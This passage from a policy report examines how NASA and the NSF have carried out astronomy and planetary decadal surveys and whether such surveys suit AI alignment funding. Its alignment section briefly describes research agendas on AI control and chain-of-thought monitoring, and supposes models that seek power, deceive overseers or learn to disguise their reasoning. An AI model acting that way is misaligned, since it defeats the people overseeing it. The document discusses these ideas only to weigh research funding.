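| 1 | Mars rover to collect samples for return to Earth | $3.5 billion | Fly only if NASA can hold the cost to about $2.5 billion; otherwise postpone or cancel |
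| 2 | Jupiter Europa Orbiter | $4.7 billion | Fly only with a cheaper design and a larger planetary budget, and without losing any other recommended mission |
| 3 | Uranus orbiter and probe | $2.7 billion | Start even if both missions above go ahead; reduce or cancel if the cost grows significantly |
| 4 or 5 | Enceladus orbiter | $1.9 billion | Consider only if a higher-ranked flagship cannot fly or extra money appears, and only if there is no Europa orbiter |
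| 4 or 5 | Venus climate mission | $2.4 billion | Consider only if a higher-ranked flagship cannot fly or extra money appears |

The committee ranked Mars first and Europa second because the cost of Mars was easier to spread over time. The National Research Council explains that the committee found it hard to separate the two on scientific return per dollar. But NASA could split the return of Mars samples into three missions over two or three decades, while it would have to pay for the Europa orbiter over a much shorter period.

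The committee chose the $2.5 billion limit partly because it was the most that members thought the rover should take from the decade's budget. They also based it on the contractor's slightly lower estimate for flying the existing design without the European rover that was supposed to share the landing. Squyres, the committee's chair, told the National Space Society that if the rover cost more, "we'll cancel it and go to the next on the list." The planetary scientist Fran Bagenal, who thought her field had already spent too much time on Mars, told Scientific American in *NASA Takes Aim at Mars Instead of Europa* that she found it "hard to imagine" NASA staying within the limit.

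Another rule depended on the result of a future engineering test. The rover would use the landing system that Curiosity was due to try out in 2012. If the landing worked, NASA should aim to launch the new rover in 2018. If it failed and engineers could not fix the problem in time, the rover should drop below other flagships in priority. Curiosity landed safely, so NASA never needed the second half of the rule.

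The committee also said that in a general cut, NASA should first reduce or delay flagships, and turn to its lines of small and medium missions only if that didn't save enough. Research grants and technology development should have high priority throughout. Under the budget that NASA expected, the Europa orbiter dropped out while the lower-ranked Uranus mission stayed in, so NASA could not have followed the committee's advice by using the ranking alone.

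### When the money fell

NASA needed the rules almost at once. Shortly before the survey came out, SpaceNews reported that the White House budget request of February 2011 projected that planetary spending would fall from $1.54 billion in 2012 to $1.25 billion by 2016. NASA turned down the $4.7 billion Europa orbiter that year. Scientists then proposed cheaper designs, including Clipper, a spacecraft that would fly past Europa 32 times instead of orbiting it. They put its cost at between $1.98 billion and $2.2 billion before launch, according to SpaceNews.

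In 2012 NASA also withdrew from its joint Mars project with Europe. When it talked of resuming Mars missions later in the decade, some outer-planet scientists objected, telling Spaceflight Now that the survey ranked Europa ahead of less ambitious Mars missions if the flagship rover was cancelled. They were right, because the committee had written that if sample return could not go ahead, the other flagships should take precedence over lesser Mars projects. NASA eventually chose a new rover that would collect samples, and Squyres, writing in the 2015 review by the National Academies, accepted it as the start of the sample-return effort. The rover, named Perseverance, landed in 2021.

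The National Academies concluded in the same review that the rules were enough to absorb a cut from $1.5 billion to $1.2 billion and keep the programme viable. That seems fair, because NASA knew to shrink its flagships first without convening a new committee. But the rules helped much more with starting a cheaper mission than with controlling its cost afterwards. Clipper launched in October 2024 with an expected lifetime cost of about $5.2 billion. Even allowing for inflation, and for the launch and operations that the early figure left out, that is not far from the price that had made the original orbiter unaffordable.

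### Midterm assessments and standing committees

The midterm assessment gives the Academies a chance to notice this kind of cost growth. The Roman telescope, Astro2010's leading space project, had an independent cost estimate of $1.6 billion in 2010. NASA later adopted a larger mirror and added an instrument for photographing planets around other stars. In 2016 the midterm committee recommended another independent cost review and told NASA to scale the telescope back if its cost threatened the rest of the programme. NASA commissioned the review and in 2017 ordered the project to cut its cost to $3.2 billion. The midterm committee helped restrain the growth, but by then the target was twice the estimate astronomers had used to rank the project.

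Between reviews, the National Academies rely on a standing committee for each discipline to follow how agencies carry out a survey. These committees have tended to suspend their work while the next survey is under way. In 2015 the Academies suggested that the committees keep working during that time, provided they discuss only the current programme. The Academies also admitted that the advisory system was poor at giving agencies quick advice on large missions between surveys.

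New discoveries are harder to accommodate than revised cost estimates, because a midterm committee may not reopen the scientific priorities. Evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating emerged while astronomers were working towards the 2001 survey, and it changed what cosmologists most wanted to study. In such cases the Academies expect standing committees and midterm reviewers to note the development for the next survey to act on. Planetary scientists can respond faster through NASA's Discovery programme, which holds competitions for small missions that teams can develop in about three years.

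This arrangement works for astronomy partly because, as the National Academies found, scientific priorities usually carry over from one survey to the next. AI researchers could not assume that their priorities would do the same.

### Developing a flagship before committing to it

Astro2020's first choice for a new flagship was a space telescope with a mirror about six metres across, to look for signs of life on planets around other stars. The committee expected it to cost about $11 billion and launch in the first half of the 2040s. With Webb's history in mind, the committee did not ask NASA to start building it immediately.

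It recommended that the telescope first enter a Great Observatories Mission and Technology Maturation Program. Engineers and scientists would spend several years developing the necessary technology and working out how much science they could get for the money. NASA would commit to construction only after a review had checked the plan against the agency's likely budgets. About five years after the telescope entered the programme, NASA would start similar work on an X-ray mission and a far-infrared mission, each with a target cost of $3 billion to $5 billion.

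The maturation programme addresses CATE's main weakness, since NASA would make the expensive decision when engineers know much more about the design. Elvis had complained in 2016 that an earlier concept for such a telescope had a poor case for being able to find life and might need an entirely different technology. The programme gives NASA time to find out whether he was right. But by the time of the review, hundreds of astronomers will have spent years on the telescope and will not want it to be stopped. The programme will save money only if the reviewers are willing to recommend stopping the telescope.

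### The complaint about flagships

All these precautions concern a few very large missions, and some scientists think surveys pay too much attention to such missions. Mark Sykes, the planetary scientist who wanted public comment on draft reports, told Congress in 2019 that people are "too distracted by the bright shiny objects", as Foust (2019) reported in *Astrophysicists Gear Up for 2020 Decadal Survey*. Kennicutt had the same complaint about astronomy.

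Elvis's explanation is that a proposal for one giant mission attracts many scientists, who then argue for it together. Several smaller missions may have more supporters between them, but those supporters are divided and so less vocal. Politicians, too, find it easier to back "the best" mission than "the two best". Elvis estimates that the cost of flagships has been growing by about 10 per cent a year above inflation in astrophysics and 15 per cent in planetary science, so each field can now afford only one at a time. If that one fails, the field has little else. Hubble's flawed mirror would have been a disaster if astronauts had not been able to correct it.

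He doesn't measure how support for large and small missions affects rankings, and Astro2010 is at least one counterexample, because it ranked extra money for modest Explorer missions above two large observatories. But his explanation fits Webb well. He proposes presenting several missions as a package, as NASA did in the 1980s when it promoted Hubble, Chandra and Spitzer as the Great Observatories. He also wants the statement of task and the decision rules to favour a range of missions over a single giant one.

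The usual reply is that surveys cover small missions only briefly because they deliberately leave them to competitions. The planetary committee named no Discovery missions. It strongly supported the programme, asked NASA to hold competitions at regular intervals, preferably no more than 24 months apart, and left peer reviewers to pick the winners. The National Academies recommend this approach because it lets teams propose designs that a survey committee would not have thought of.

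This is a good answer to Sykes as long as the competitions have money, but a flagship that overruns its budget can take that money. The planetary committee listed periods of fewer Discovery missions among the consequences of past optimism about costs, and warned that a 30 per cent overrun on a multibillion-dollar mission could distort the whole programme. Its rules therefore made flagships the first missions to cut.

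The reply doesn't address what Elvis wants, which is several powerful telescopes working at different wavelengths at the same time. These are too expensive for a small-mission competition. The planetary committee also thought that NASA needed flagships. It judged that they had consistently delivered a high scientific return for their cost, and that small missions alone could not explore the outer planets in any depth.

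## Do NASA and NSF carry out what the surveys recommend?

NASA and the NSF usually adopt a survey's priorities, but many projects take far longer than a decade and some never happen. Only about a third of the projects requested in the first six astronomy surveys were operating within fifteen years on mostly federal money. NASA has flown the top-ranked space mission from every survey between 1982 and 2010, although three of the four took more than fifteen years. The NSF has been less consistent, and still hasn't committed construction money to the giant telescope that astronomers ranked first among ground-based projects in 2001.

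### What the law requires

Section 20305 of the U.S. Code's *Title 51—National and Commercial Space Programs* requires NASA to commission decadal surveys, but not to carry out their recommendations. NASA's administrator must periodically arrange for the National Academies to assess Earth science, space science and aeronautics research and recommend priorities for the next decade. NASA must also ask each survey committee to name events that would justify reopening those priorities, such as large cost growth or a scientific advance.

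Another provision, from 2010, comes slightly closer to requiring NASA to follow the surveys. Under the U.S. Code's *Decadal results* (2021), NASA "shall take into account" the current surveys when it submits the President's budget request to Congress, but it can still reject their recommendations.

Congress went further for planetary science. In November 2011, the year the planetary survey came out, it passed a spending act requiring NASA to implement the survey's recommendations and follow its decision rules. The U.S. Code's *National Academies decadal surveys* (2020) reprints the passage, which also required "a strict adherence" to the survey's advice that a balanced programme include a flagship mission. But NASA had to include the flagship only if it could scale the mission down appropriately and pay for it from the money Congress provided. Such requirements also normally expire with the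 funding they cover. Congress could give this order because planetary science has one dominant funder, which alignment lacks.

None of these provisions mentions the NSF. NASA can adopt a survey's first choice and build it, whereas the NSF, as the National Academies explain, invites proposals, puts them through peer review, and contracts with other organisations to build and run facilities. A ground-based telescope that ranks first therefore needs a group of universities or institutes willing to design it, and often to find much of the money. The NSF pays for its largest projects from a construction account shared by all the sciences it supports, so a telescope may also have to compete for funding with projects in other fields, such as a research ship.

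Rieke says that the agencies and Congress largely accept a survey's priorities as their own. According to NASA's *Heliophysics Decadal Survey* page, the agency uses surveys to set priorities for its missions and its other work. SpacePolicyOnline's *National Academies* page describes the priorities as "usually strictly followed, budgets permitting". The budget condition matters because an agency can endorse every priority in a survey and still lack the money to carry them all out.

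### Scoring the first six surveys

Pan and Trimble sorted the requests in the first six reports into five classes by how soon each project began operating and who paid for most of it.

| Survey | Requests | Within 15 years, mostly federal money | Within 15 years, mostly other money | Later, mostly federal money | Later, mostly other money | Never, or very unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964, Whitford | 13 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
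| 1972, Greenstein | 21 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1982, Field | 21 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 1991, Bahcall | 29 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| 2001, McKee and Taylor | 23 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 2010, Blandford | 23 | 10 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| **Total** | **130** | **46** | **12.5** | **21** | **10.5** | **40** |

The first column of outcomes includes three projects that Pan and Trimble list separately as "similar" to what the survey recommended. The totals here are sums of the rows, and they differ slightly from the printed totals of 129 requests and 38 in the last column. On the corrected figures, 35 per cent of the requests were operating within fifteen years on mostly federal money, 34 per cent happened later or with other money, and 31 per cent never happened.

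The 2010 row is the least reliable. Pan and Trimble count 23 requests in it but only 15 in their detailed list for the same survey, and they don't explain the difference. They were also writing in 2023, two years before the fifteen-year period ended, so some of the outcomes were forecasts. The other five surveys made 107 requests, which divide into 36, 35 and 36 among the three outcomes, so the conclusion that each outcome accounts for about a third doesn't depend on the 2010 row.

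The middle third is a generous category. For 2001 it includes an X-ray observatory and a gravitational-wave observatory, both now mainly European projects that Pan and Trimble expect in the mid-2030s. They also give the giant ground-based telescope partial credit for smaller instruments, one of which opened in 1998, three years before the survey. Their 2001 project list marks nine prompt federal successes and four failures, but their scorecard has eight and six, so single figures could easily be off by one or two.

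But some of the failures did no harm. Pan and Trimble say that astronomers would no longer have wanted many of the abandoned projects by the time they could have been completed, and would not want them now. An agency arguably serves astronomy better by dropping an obsolete telescope than by building it because a survey once recommended it.

Large projects in the 2001 survey did much worse than medium and small ones. Only one of the seven large projects was operating within fifteen years on mostly federal money, compared with eight of the 16 medium and small ones. The one large project was an upgrade to an existing radio telescope, the Very Large Array. Engineers finished the upgrade in 2012, on time and within budget. Pan and Trimble find that for projects in general, the time from request to construction or launch was once under ten years and is now much longer.

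The share of requests that came to nothing has fallen, from nine of 21 in 1982 to six of 23 in 2001 and four of 23 in 2010. This may be partly because recommendations have become less specific. Pan and Trimble note that many in the latest two surveys are for areas of research, with the agencies choosing the projects later, and a recommendation to spend more on modest missions is much easier to fulfil than one for a particular observatory. Committees may also have become more realistic, and the independent cost estimates introduced in 2010 may have helped.

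These figures do not show how much difference the surveys made, because there is no comparison case without them. NASA might have built a large X-ray telescope without a ranking. Pan and Trimble admit a similar problem in judging the worth of the completed facilities, which they cannot compare with a "placebo control", in which nobody built anything of the sort, or with a different facility that had a similar purpose. Survey committees also know roughly what the agencies' plans and expected budgets are, so some of the agreement between the lists and the results may exist because committees recommended what was already likely to happen.

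### How the list for the 1990s fared

Bahcall is much more positive. Several years after his committee reported, he wrote that it had been "spectacularly successful" in getting its recommendations carried out, and that the highest-priority initiatives in each of the first four surveys "were successfully undertaken".

Bahcall's evidence is a set of tables covering 17 programmes. All four large programmes were under construction or in development, as were the three small ones that the committee had offered as examples. The top three of the ten moderate programmes had started: adaptive optics, an ultraviolet satellite, and an infrared telescope carried in an aircraft. Physicists had in effect achieved another of the ten, an upgrade to a detector for high-energy cosmic rays. Bahcall describes the programmes in the middle of the list as moderately successful. Tight budgets had blocked the last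 two, a large solar telescope and an extension of the Very Large Array.

Pan and Trimble count 29 requests in the same survey, 12 more than Bahcall covers in his tables. They judge that 11 were operating within fifteen years on mostly federal money and that seven never happened. Bahcall counts a programme as a success if an agency has started developing it, whereas Pan and Trimble require a working instrument. The difference matters for the millimetre-wave radio array, one of Bahcall's four large programmes, which became ALMA in Chile and produced its first science in 2011, twenty years after the survey.

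Bahcall is right that top-ranked projects usually go ahead, but agencies don't necessarily carry out most of a list on time. Of the 29 requests in his survey, 22 (76 per cent) were eventually built with money from one source or another, compared with 54 to 62 per cent for the three earlier surveys. He had reason to credit the ranking for some of this. He thinks his visits to Washington were especially useful for the infrared space telescope, the airborne telescope, the radio array and experiments on radiation left over from the early universe. The visits also helped persuade the military to declassify its research on adaptive optics, which let astronomers use work the government had already paid for.

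Bahcall's committee gave its highest ground-based priority to repairing existing equipment and supporting the people who used it. He judged this recommendation "wonderfully successful" at NASA but only modestly so at the NSF. He attributed this partly to the NSF's heavy spending on the Gemini telescopes, two of the large projects his committee had recommended, and on LIGO, a gravitational-wave detector that was not on its list. Astronomers can easily check whether an agency has built a new telescope, because it has a construction budget and a completion date. Proving that an agency neglected maintenance is harder because, as Bahcall said, nobody knows how bad things would have been without the recommendation.

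### Roman: ranked first in 2010, launched in 2026

NASA launched the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope on 30 August 2026, sixteen years after Astro2010 ranked it first among large space projects. The telescope will survey wide areas of the sky in infrared to study dark matter, dark energy and planets around other stars. According to Space.com's *SpaceX launches NASA's Roman Space Telescope on Falcon Heavy rocket*, development took more than a decade and $4 billion, and engineers used parts of an unused spy satellite.

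When Roman launched, NASA said it was ahead of schedule and on budget, which is fair by the schedule and budget NASA set after the survey. But the telescope astronomers had ranked was cheaper, at an estimated $1.6 billion, and Roman missed Pan and Trimble's fifteen-year limit by a year. The example suggests some caution about treating a late project as a failure. Roman is more capable than the telescope in the survey, and if it works, few astronomers are likely to care much about the extra year.

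The first Trump administration also proposed cancelling the telescope in its budget requests for 2019, 2020 and 2021, but Congress funded it each time. The telescope then had "a close brush with cancellation in 2025", according to Popular Science's *NASA's Nancy Grace Roman space telescope launches*. Trump said "I'm supplying you all that money" when he telephoned to offer his congratulations during NASA's news conference after the launch (Rabie 2026, *Trump Repeatedly Tried to Cancel the Roman Space Telescope*).

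Roman is a good example of how a survey can protect a project. Its supporters could tell Congress that astronomers had compared it with the alternatives and ranked it first, and a project backed only by its own team would have been easier to cancel. But by 2025 NASA had nearly finished the telescope, and legislators may have been unwilling to scrap it whatever its rank. The first-term proposals are a better test of the ranking's influence, because much of the money was still unspent.

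Roman also fulfils part of another recommendation. Astro2010's first choice among medium-sized space projects was technology for studying Earth-like planets, and Roman carries a coronagraph, an instrument that blocks a star's glare so that astronomers can photograph the planets near it. NASA says this technology could be used in the Habitable Worlds Observatory, its name for the large telescope that Astro2020 ranked first among new flagships. NASA still called the observatory a concept in August 2026, which is consistent with the survey's plan for several years of development, so it is too early to say whether NASA will carry out Astro2020's main recommendation.

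### The giant telescopes

The surveys have ranked a giant telescope near the top of their recommendations to the NSF for a quarter of a century. The 2001 survey ranked a telescope of about 30 metres first among ground-based projects and priced it at $300 million. Rieke puts the cost at $700 million to $1 billion by 2010. The telescope had to compete again in Astro2010, which ranked it third. Astro2020 ranked it first again, as a programme covering two telescopes, the Giant Magellan Telescope in Chile and the Thirty Meter Telescope, planned for Mauna Kea in Hawaii. Rival American-led groups were developing the two telescopes with foreign partners.

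The NSF had enough money for roughly one of the two telescopes. In 2024 its spending on giant telescopes was capped at $1.6 billion, according to Space.com's *This giant telescope could discover habitable exoplanets and secrets of our universe*, and both groups sought more private and overseas donations. Astro2020 had ranked the programme above other ground-based projects but had not ranked either telescope above the other, so the NSF couldn't use the survey to choose between them.

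Giant Magellan is further along. GMTO Corporation's *Giant Magellan Telescope Names Daniel T. Jaffe as President* (2026) reports that the NSF moved the project into its final design phase in June 2025. That phase is one of the last steps before a project can receive federal construction money. At a meeting in April 2026, Jaffe said that partners had already invested more than $1 billion and that manufacturers were working on 40 per cent of the components. He hoped to finish the design phase by mid-2027 and begin full construction in the 2028 fiscal year, if the NSF and Congress agreed.

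The Thirty Meter Telescope has a more difficult problem, because many Native Hawaiians regard Mauna Kea as sacred, and opposition halted construction there. A survey's ranking does not persuade people who object to a telescope on their mountain. Pan and Trimble conclude that astronomers need to consider culture and heritage as well as sky quality when choosing a site. Banks (2026) reports in *Thirty Meter Telescope rejects La Palma as alternative host site* that in September 2026 the project turned down a €1 billion funding package to build at its alternative site on La Palma, in the Canary Islands.

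On 2 December 2026 the NSF nevertheless moved this telescope into final design too. EconoTimes' *NSF Advances Thirty-Meter Telescope Project to Final Design Phase* reports that the decision followed a year of work on the project's engineering, finances, governance and site. The project must pass quarterly checks to stay in this phase. The NSF will also look at permits, environmental compliance and relations with Hawaiian communities before it starts the final review by an outside panel. Passing that review wouldn't guarantee construction, and the project isn't currently asking the NSF for money.

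Both American telescope projects are therefore continuing, but neither has a federal commitment to build it. The European Southern Observatory has a 39-metre telescope under full construction in Chile and expects to open it in 2029. Much of the science the 2001 committee wanted will probably get done, but European astronomers will do a lot of it first.

NSF can carry out a survey's top recommendation. With the Department of Energy, it built the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, Astro2010's first choice among large ground-based projects. NSF has announced that the observatory has begun its survey of the sky. Unlike the giant telescopes, Rubin was a single project that two federal agencies had agreed to pay for.

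### Projects that were not on the list

Some of the most successful projects in astronomy owe little to a survey. Pan and Trimble give the example of COBE, the first satellite to study the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the hot early universe. No survey ever quite ranked it. In 1974 several teams answered a general NASA call for modest missions, and NASA made them combine their proposals into one satellite. It flew in 1989 and showed that the radiation has almost exactly the spectrum the Big Bang theory predicts. It also found the slight unevenness from which galaxies later grew. Two of its leaders, John Mather and George Smoot, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2006.

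COBE shows that a field needs some money that its ranking committee doesn't allocate. It doesn't show that survey committees choose badly, since they deliberately leave most small missions to competitions, which is roughly how NASA found COBE. The satellite also changed what later committees wanted. Bahcall's committee included follow-up experiments on the background radiation among its small programmes, and Bahcall was proud that the survey had helped them get funding.

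A survey's recommendation did not secure lasting support for a later project of the same kind as COBE, which had flown without a ranking. Astro2020 recommended CMB-S4, a set of instruments in Chile and at the South Pole that would measure the background radiation in much greater detail. The NSF and the Department of Energy were to share the cost. By 2023, according to Pan and Trimble, the project was in difficulty because the South Pole station could not supply enough electricity. In 2025 the two agencies withdrew their support.

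Congress and NASA sometimes add projects themselves. Congress directed NASA to develop a lander for Jupiter's moon Europa, a mission the 2011 planetary survey had neither recommended nor examined. Physics Today's *NASA urged to stay on course by planetary science review panel* reports that the midterm committee warned about the lander in 2018. NASA has not built it. The committee also criticised NASA for bypassing the survey when it opened its medium-sized mission line to proposals for exploring liquid environments on other worlds. NASA may have been right to want these proposals in the competition, but planetary scientists had spent two years agreeing on the destinations for those missions, and their agreement counts for less if the agency can add another one halfway through the decade.

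### Defending a budget

A survey may help a field keep its funding even when the field doesn't get the projects it asked for. In the usual example, planetary scientists rallied behind their 2011 survey, and Congress then reversed part of the threatened cuts. Squyres, in the National Academies' review, concludes from this that decision makers listen when a broad community speaks with "one clear and forceful voice".

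Squyres chaired the survey, so his opinion of its influence needs independent support. The spending act of November 2011 provides it, because legislators used the act to order NASA to follow the survey's decision rules, only months after the report came out. They don't often give an agency such an order. Still, the survey only softened the cuts to NASA's planetary budget, which were significant early in the decade, according to the National Academies' *NASA Makes Progress Toward Science Priorities Outlined in 2013-2022 Planetary Decadal Survey* (2018).

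NASA didn't distribute the effects quite as the survey had recommended. The National Academies found that it had met or exceeded the recommendations for research grants and technology, which were both meant to be protected. But it had fallen behind on small and medium missions, which were supposed to be cut back only after the flagships. The two flagships in development were cheaper than the versions the survey had considered, so NASA had at least started saving money in the right place. It then seems to have found it easier to postpone a competition for a small mission than to stop work on a large one already under way.

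Earth scientists had a similar experience a few years earlier. NASA's Earth science budget fell by more than 30 per cent in real terms between 2000 and 2007. In 2005, while the field's first survey was in progress, its committee warned in an interim report that the national system of environmental satellites was "at risk of collapse". The full report followed in 2007 and attracted wide press coverage, including an editorial in the *Washington Post*. Berrien Moore, the survey's co-chair, writes in the National Academies' review that Congress began to increase the budget almost immediately, although the recession limited the increases. The first of the survey's recommended missions, a satellite to measure soil moisture, did not launch until January 2015, nearly eight years after the report.

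Moore was also judging his own work, and the satellites were in trouble, which might have moved Congress without a survey. The most recent budget fight allows a rough comparison between sciences that have surveys and sciences that mostly don't. For the 2026 fiscal year, the White House asked Congress to cut NASA's science budget by almost half and the NSF's budget by more than half, each to about $3.9 billion. In January 2026 Congress gave NASA science $7.25 billion and the NSF $8.75 billion, both only slightly less than the year before. All of NASA's science divisions have decadal surveys, while the NSF also supports chemistry, mathematics, computing and many other fields that do not plan this way. Congress protected the two about equally, so the surveys probably weren't the main reason it rejected the cuts.

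Surveys may matter more when Congress is deciding which projects to protect within a budget, as it did with Roman, but Congress doesn't always protect what they recommend. According to The Planetary Society's *What Is the Decadal Survey?*, the top recommendation of the current planetary survey, for 2023 to 2032, is that NASA complete its campaign to bring samples back from Mars. The campaign had become extremely expensive, and the White House proposed ending it. Congress agreed to stop supporting the existing programme in the same act that saved most of NASA's science budget. Perseverance has been collecting the samples since 2021, but NASA has no funded mission to fetch them.

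## Does the method suit a young field of small projects?

A single ranked list would not suit most of today's alignment research, because most grants are small and funders can spread their money across many of them. Survey committees in other sciences have ranked large shared facilities and mostly left small grants to peer review. But alignment researchers also need a few expensive resources that they would have to share, and a committee could usefully compare those.

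### Why a telescope forces a choice

Astronomers need a ranking because a telescope is indivisible, shared, expensive and slow to build. Most alignment projects have these properties only weakly, if at all.

The most important difference is that a telescope can't be usefully built in part, while alignment research can be funded in small amounts. An agency with $1 billion and two telescope proposals costing $800 million each has to choose between them. A funder considering two alignment agendas can partly fund both, which is often better because the first few researchers on a neglected question usually achieve more than the same number added to a crowded one.

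Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first £1 million spent on debate would reduce risk by 10 units and the second by 4, while the first £1 million spent on interpretability would reduce it by 7. Debate ranks first, but a funder with £2 million would get 14 units by spending it all on debate and 17 by splitting it evenly. More generally, the best split is the one where an extra pound would reduce risk by the same amount in every agenda that receives money. A funder can't work out that split from a ranking. The rule is useless for a telescope, which produces no benefit until the agency has paid the full price.

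Because hundreds of astronomers will share the same instrument, those who wanted a different one have to accept the choice. Alignment researchers who think little of each other's agendas, however, can usually work on separate grants, so a funder doesn't need to settle their disagreement before paying them.

A funding choice deserves more care when the project costs more and takes longer to build. Webb took up almost 20 years of NASA's money for large astrophysics missions, whereas a funder that backs a bad alignment proposal on AISI's usual terms loses £1 million at most and can spend the next round's money differently. Astronomers can reasonably spend two years choosing an observatory that will take fifteen to build, but a ranking process that long would make little sense for alignment projects that might end before the report came out.

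Bahcall's committee for the 1990s made a similar judgment about astronomy when it ranked the large and moderate programmes but not the small ones. Bahcall explains that it left the small ones unranked because agencies could use peer review to respond quickly to new scientific or technological developments. One of the committee's examples of a small programme was a satellite, so almost every alignment grant would fall well below the cheapest class astronomers have thought worth ranking.

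This is a good argument against ranking individual grants, but someone still has to decide how much money goes to interpretability and how much to control. Those sums can be large even when each grant is small. Peer reviewers can pick the best proposals in a funding call, but they don't set its budget. A survey can advise on this kind of decision, as Bahcall's did when it recommended more emphasis on small and moderate programmes in the astronomy budget.

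Small grants can also be hard to cut short or scale down without waste. A doctoral student may need several years to master the mathematics behind a theoretical agenda, and a funder that drops the agenda after one round wastes much of that training. Teams also have a minimum useful size. Funding half of a three-person group may produce nothing, much like funding half a telescope, though far less money is at stake.

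### How small the projects are

Arb Research, a consultancy, publishes the most detailed census of the field, an annual review of technical AI safety. The third review covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts some 800 papers, posts and other links into about 70 research agendas. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded the work.

Arb also estimated how many people work on most of the agendas, in full-time equivalents. This selection gives an idea of the range.

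| Agenda | What researchers are trying to do | Estimated people | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out the computations inside a trained model, step by step | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal activity into concepts that people can interpret | 50–100 | 44 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Detect deception or other misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning | 10–100 | 17 |
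| Control | Get useful work safely out of models that may be trying to cause harm | 5–50 | 22 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Use weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 | 4 |
| Natural abstractions | Explain how different minds come to form the same concepts | 1–10 | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and of what aligning them means | 3 | 6 |

Of the 63 agendas with a headcount estimate, 45 have at most 50 people and 18 have at most ten, even using the upper estimates. Assuming each researcher costs £200,000 a year with overheads, a ten-person agenda costs £2 million a year. AISI's £27 million fund could support thirteen agendas of that size for a year, so it would not have to pick just one.

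These figures are rough. Arb's reviewers say that they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. Some of the estimates span a factor of ten. The same person can appear under several agendas, so adding up the numbers does not give the size of the field. Arb also did not collate funding figures, so the review cannot show a funder which agendas are already well funded. The general picture is probably still right, because even if the estimates are off by a factor of three, most agendas are smaller than a university department.

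The biggest exception is what Arb calls iterative alignment, adjusting a model's behaviour during or after training until its output improves. Arb estimates that more than 500 people do this, most of them at AI companies. An outside funder has little reason to rank this work, because companies already pay for it in order to sell their products.

The review also shows that an agenda, unlike a telescope project, may have nobody in charge. NASA can give a telescope to a project office with a manager, a budget and a launch date. Arb groups work into an agenda because the methods or aims are similar, or because the researchers follow the same leaders. Some agendas have a clear centre, such as Anthropic's effort to map the circuits inside its models, but Arb describes iterative alignment as "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". If a committee ranked such an agenda first, a funder would know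 which direction to support but not whom to pay, and would still have to issue a funding call.

### What an independent evaluation could examine

Astronomers' rankings became more trustworthy once a contractor started checking the costs and technical risks of the largest missions, in a review known as a CATE (cost and technical evaluation). An equivalent check on an alignment agenda would be easy to start. An evaluator could estimate the cost of salaries and computing time, and ask whether the team had budgeted for enough of both.

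The hard part is estimating what the money would buy. Engineers can estimate how faint a galaxy a six-metre mirror will detect, but alignment researchers have no agreed measure of progress, so nobody can say how much safer AI systems would be after three more years of work on debate. An evaluator who counted something else instead, such as papers, would favour agendas that produce papers easily. Arb's reviewers admit to a version of this bias in their own work, which they say mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning questions that researchers can already write a paper about.

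The field's lack of history is also a problem. The Aerospace Corporation could raise a team's cost estimate because it knew how much earlier spacecraft had grown during development. No alignment agenda has yet reached an end point comparable to a launch, so an evaluator wouldn't know how far to correct a team's claims, although scepticism would be a sensible default. The nearest thing to a record of past projects may be Arb's list of inactive agendas, which it calls its graveyard. Finding out why researchers gave up on those agendas would be a useful and inexpensive first job for an evaluator.

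An evaluator could also examine each agenda's assumptions. Arb tries to record how the work is supposed to reduce risk, what critics say about it and which versions of the alignment problem, from easy to hard, it is meant to handle. In easy versions, a model's written reasoning reflects what it is computing, and dangerous abilities are harder to produce than good behaviour. In hard versions, models commonly seek power and can deceive their overseers at the first attempt. Arb classes control as research for the worst case and chain-of-thought monitoring as research for an average case.

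Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, helps only if a model's written reasoning is faithful and training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. An evaluator could ask what evidence there is for each condition, which experiment would show that it had failed, and how much that experiment would cost. This resembles the part of a CATE in which engineers look for unproven technology. A funder would learn what could go wrong with an agenda, but not whether the agenda was worth more than another.

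Independent evaluation would often cost too much for a single grant. When a mission costs several billion dollars, an agency can easily justify paying a contractor to examine it. But spending £50,000 to evaluate a £100,000 project makes no sense when the funder could pay for the first six months and look at the results. Independent evaluation would be worth the money for a facility, or for a whole research agenda about to receive tens of millions.

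### Ocean scientists ranked their equipment

If the argument from indivisibility is right, surveys in fields with many small projects should look different from astronomy's. The clearest test is the National Research Council's *Sea Change* (2015), the first decadal survey of ocean science. Oceanographers do much of their work on small grants, but they also depend on ships, drilling equipment and networks of instruments moored at sea.

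The NSF commissioned the survey in 2013 because the cost of facilities was leaving less money for research grants. Over the previous decade, the budget of its ocean sciences division had fallen by more than 10 per cent after inflation, while the cost of running facilities had risen by about 18 per cent. Research grants and related programmes received 62 per cent of the division's money in 2000 and 46 per cent in 2014, according to Eos' *National Science Foundation to Rebalance Ocean Science Funding*. The NSF asked for no more than ten scientific priorities and for advice on dividing a flat budget between research and facilities.

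The committee gathered ideas from two town hall meetings, more than 400 online responses and over 30 earlier reports. It sorted them into about three dozen questions and merged similar ones until roughly 20 remained. At this stage it considered the diversity of the suggestions, not how many people had made each one. Organisers of an alignment survey might want to do the same, since an agenda's popularity may only reflect where the jobs are.

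To shorten the list further, the committee applied four criteria, which the National Research Council gives in order of weight:

- **Transformative potential.** Could the research radically change how scientists understand an important concept?
- **Societal impact.** Would the answer help with problems such as natural hazards, health or food supply?
- **Readiness.** Is the question clear, and do the tools and researchers to tackle it already exist?
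- **Partnership potential.** Might other agencies, companies or countries help to pay?

The committee borrowed a formal method for weighting criteria but applied the weights by "informed judgment". Of its criteria, readiness would probably transfer best to alignment, because a committee can judge whether a question is clear and whether the tools to answer it exist without knowing how much the answer would reduce risk.

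The committee kept eight questions, on subjects from sea level to life beneath the seafloor. It listed them by depth, from the ocean surface down, and did not rank them.

The committee compared the facilities by asking, for each one, which of the eight questions scientists could not answer effectively without it and for which it would merely be useful. It then recommended cuts of different sizes to the three biggest items, which together took more than half of the division's budget.

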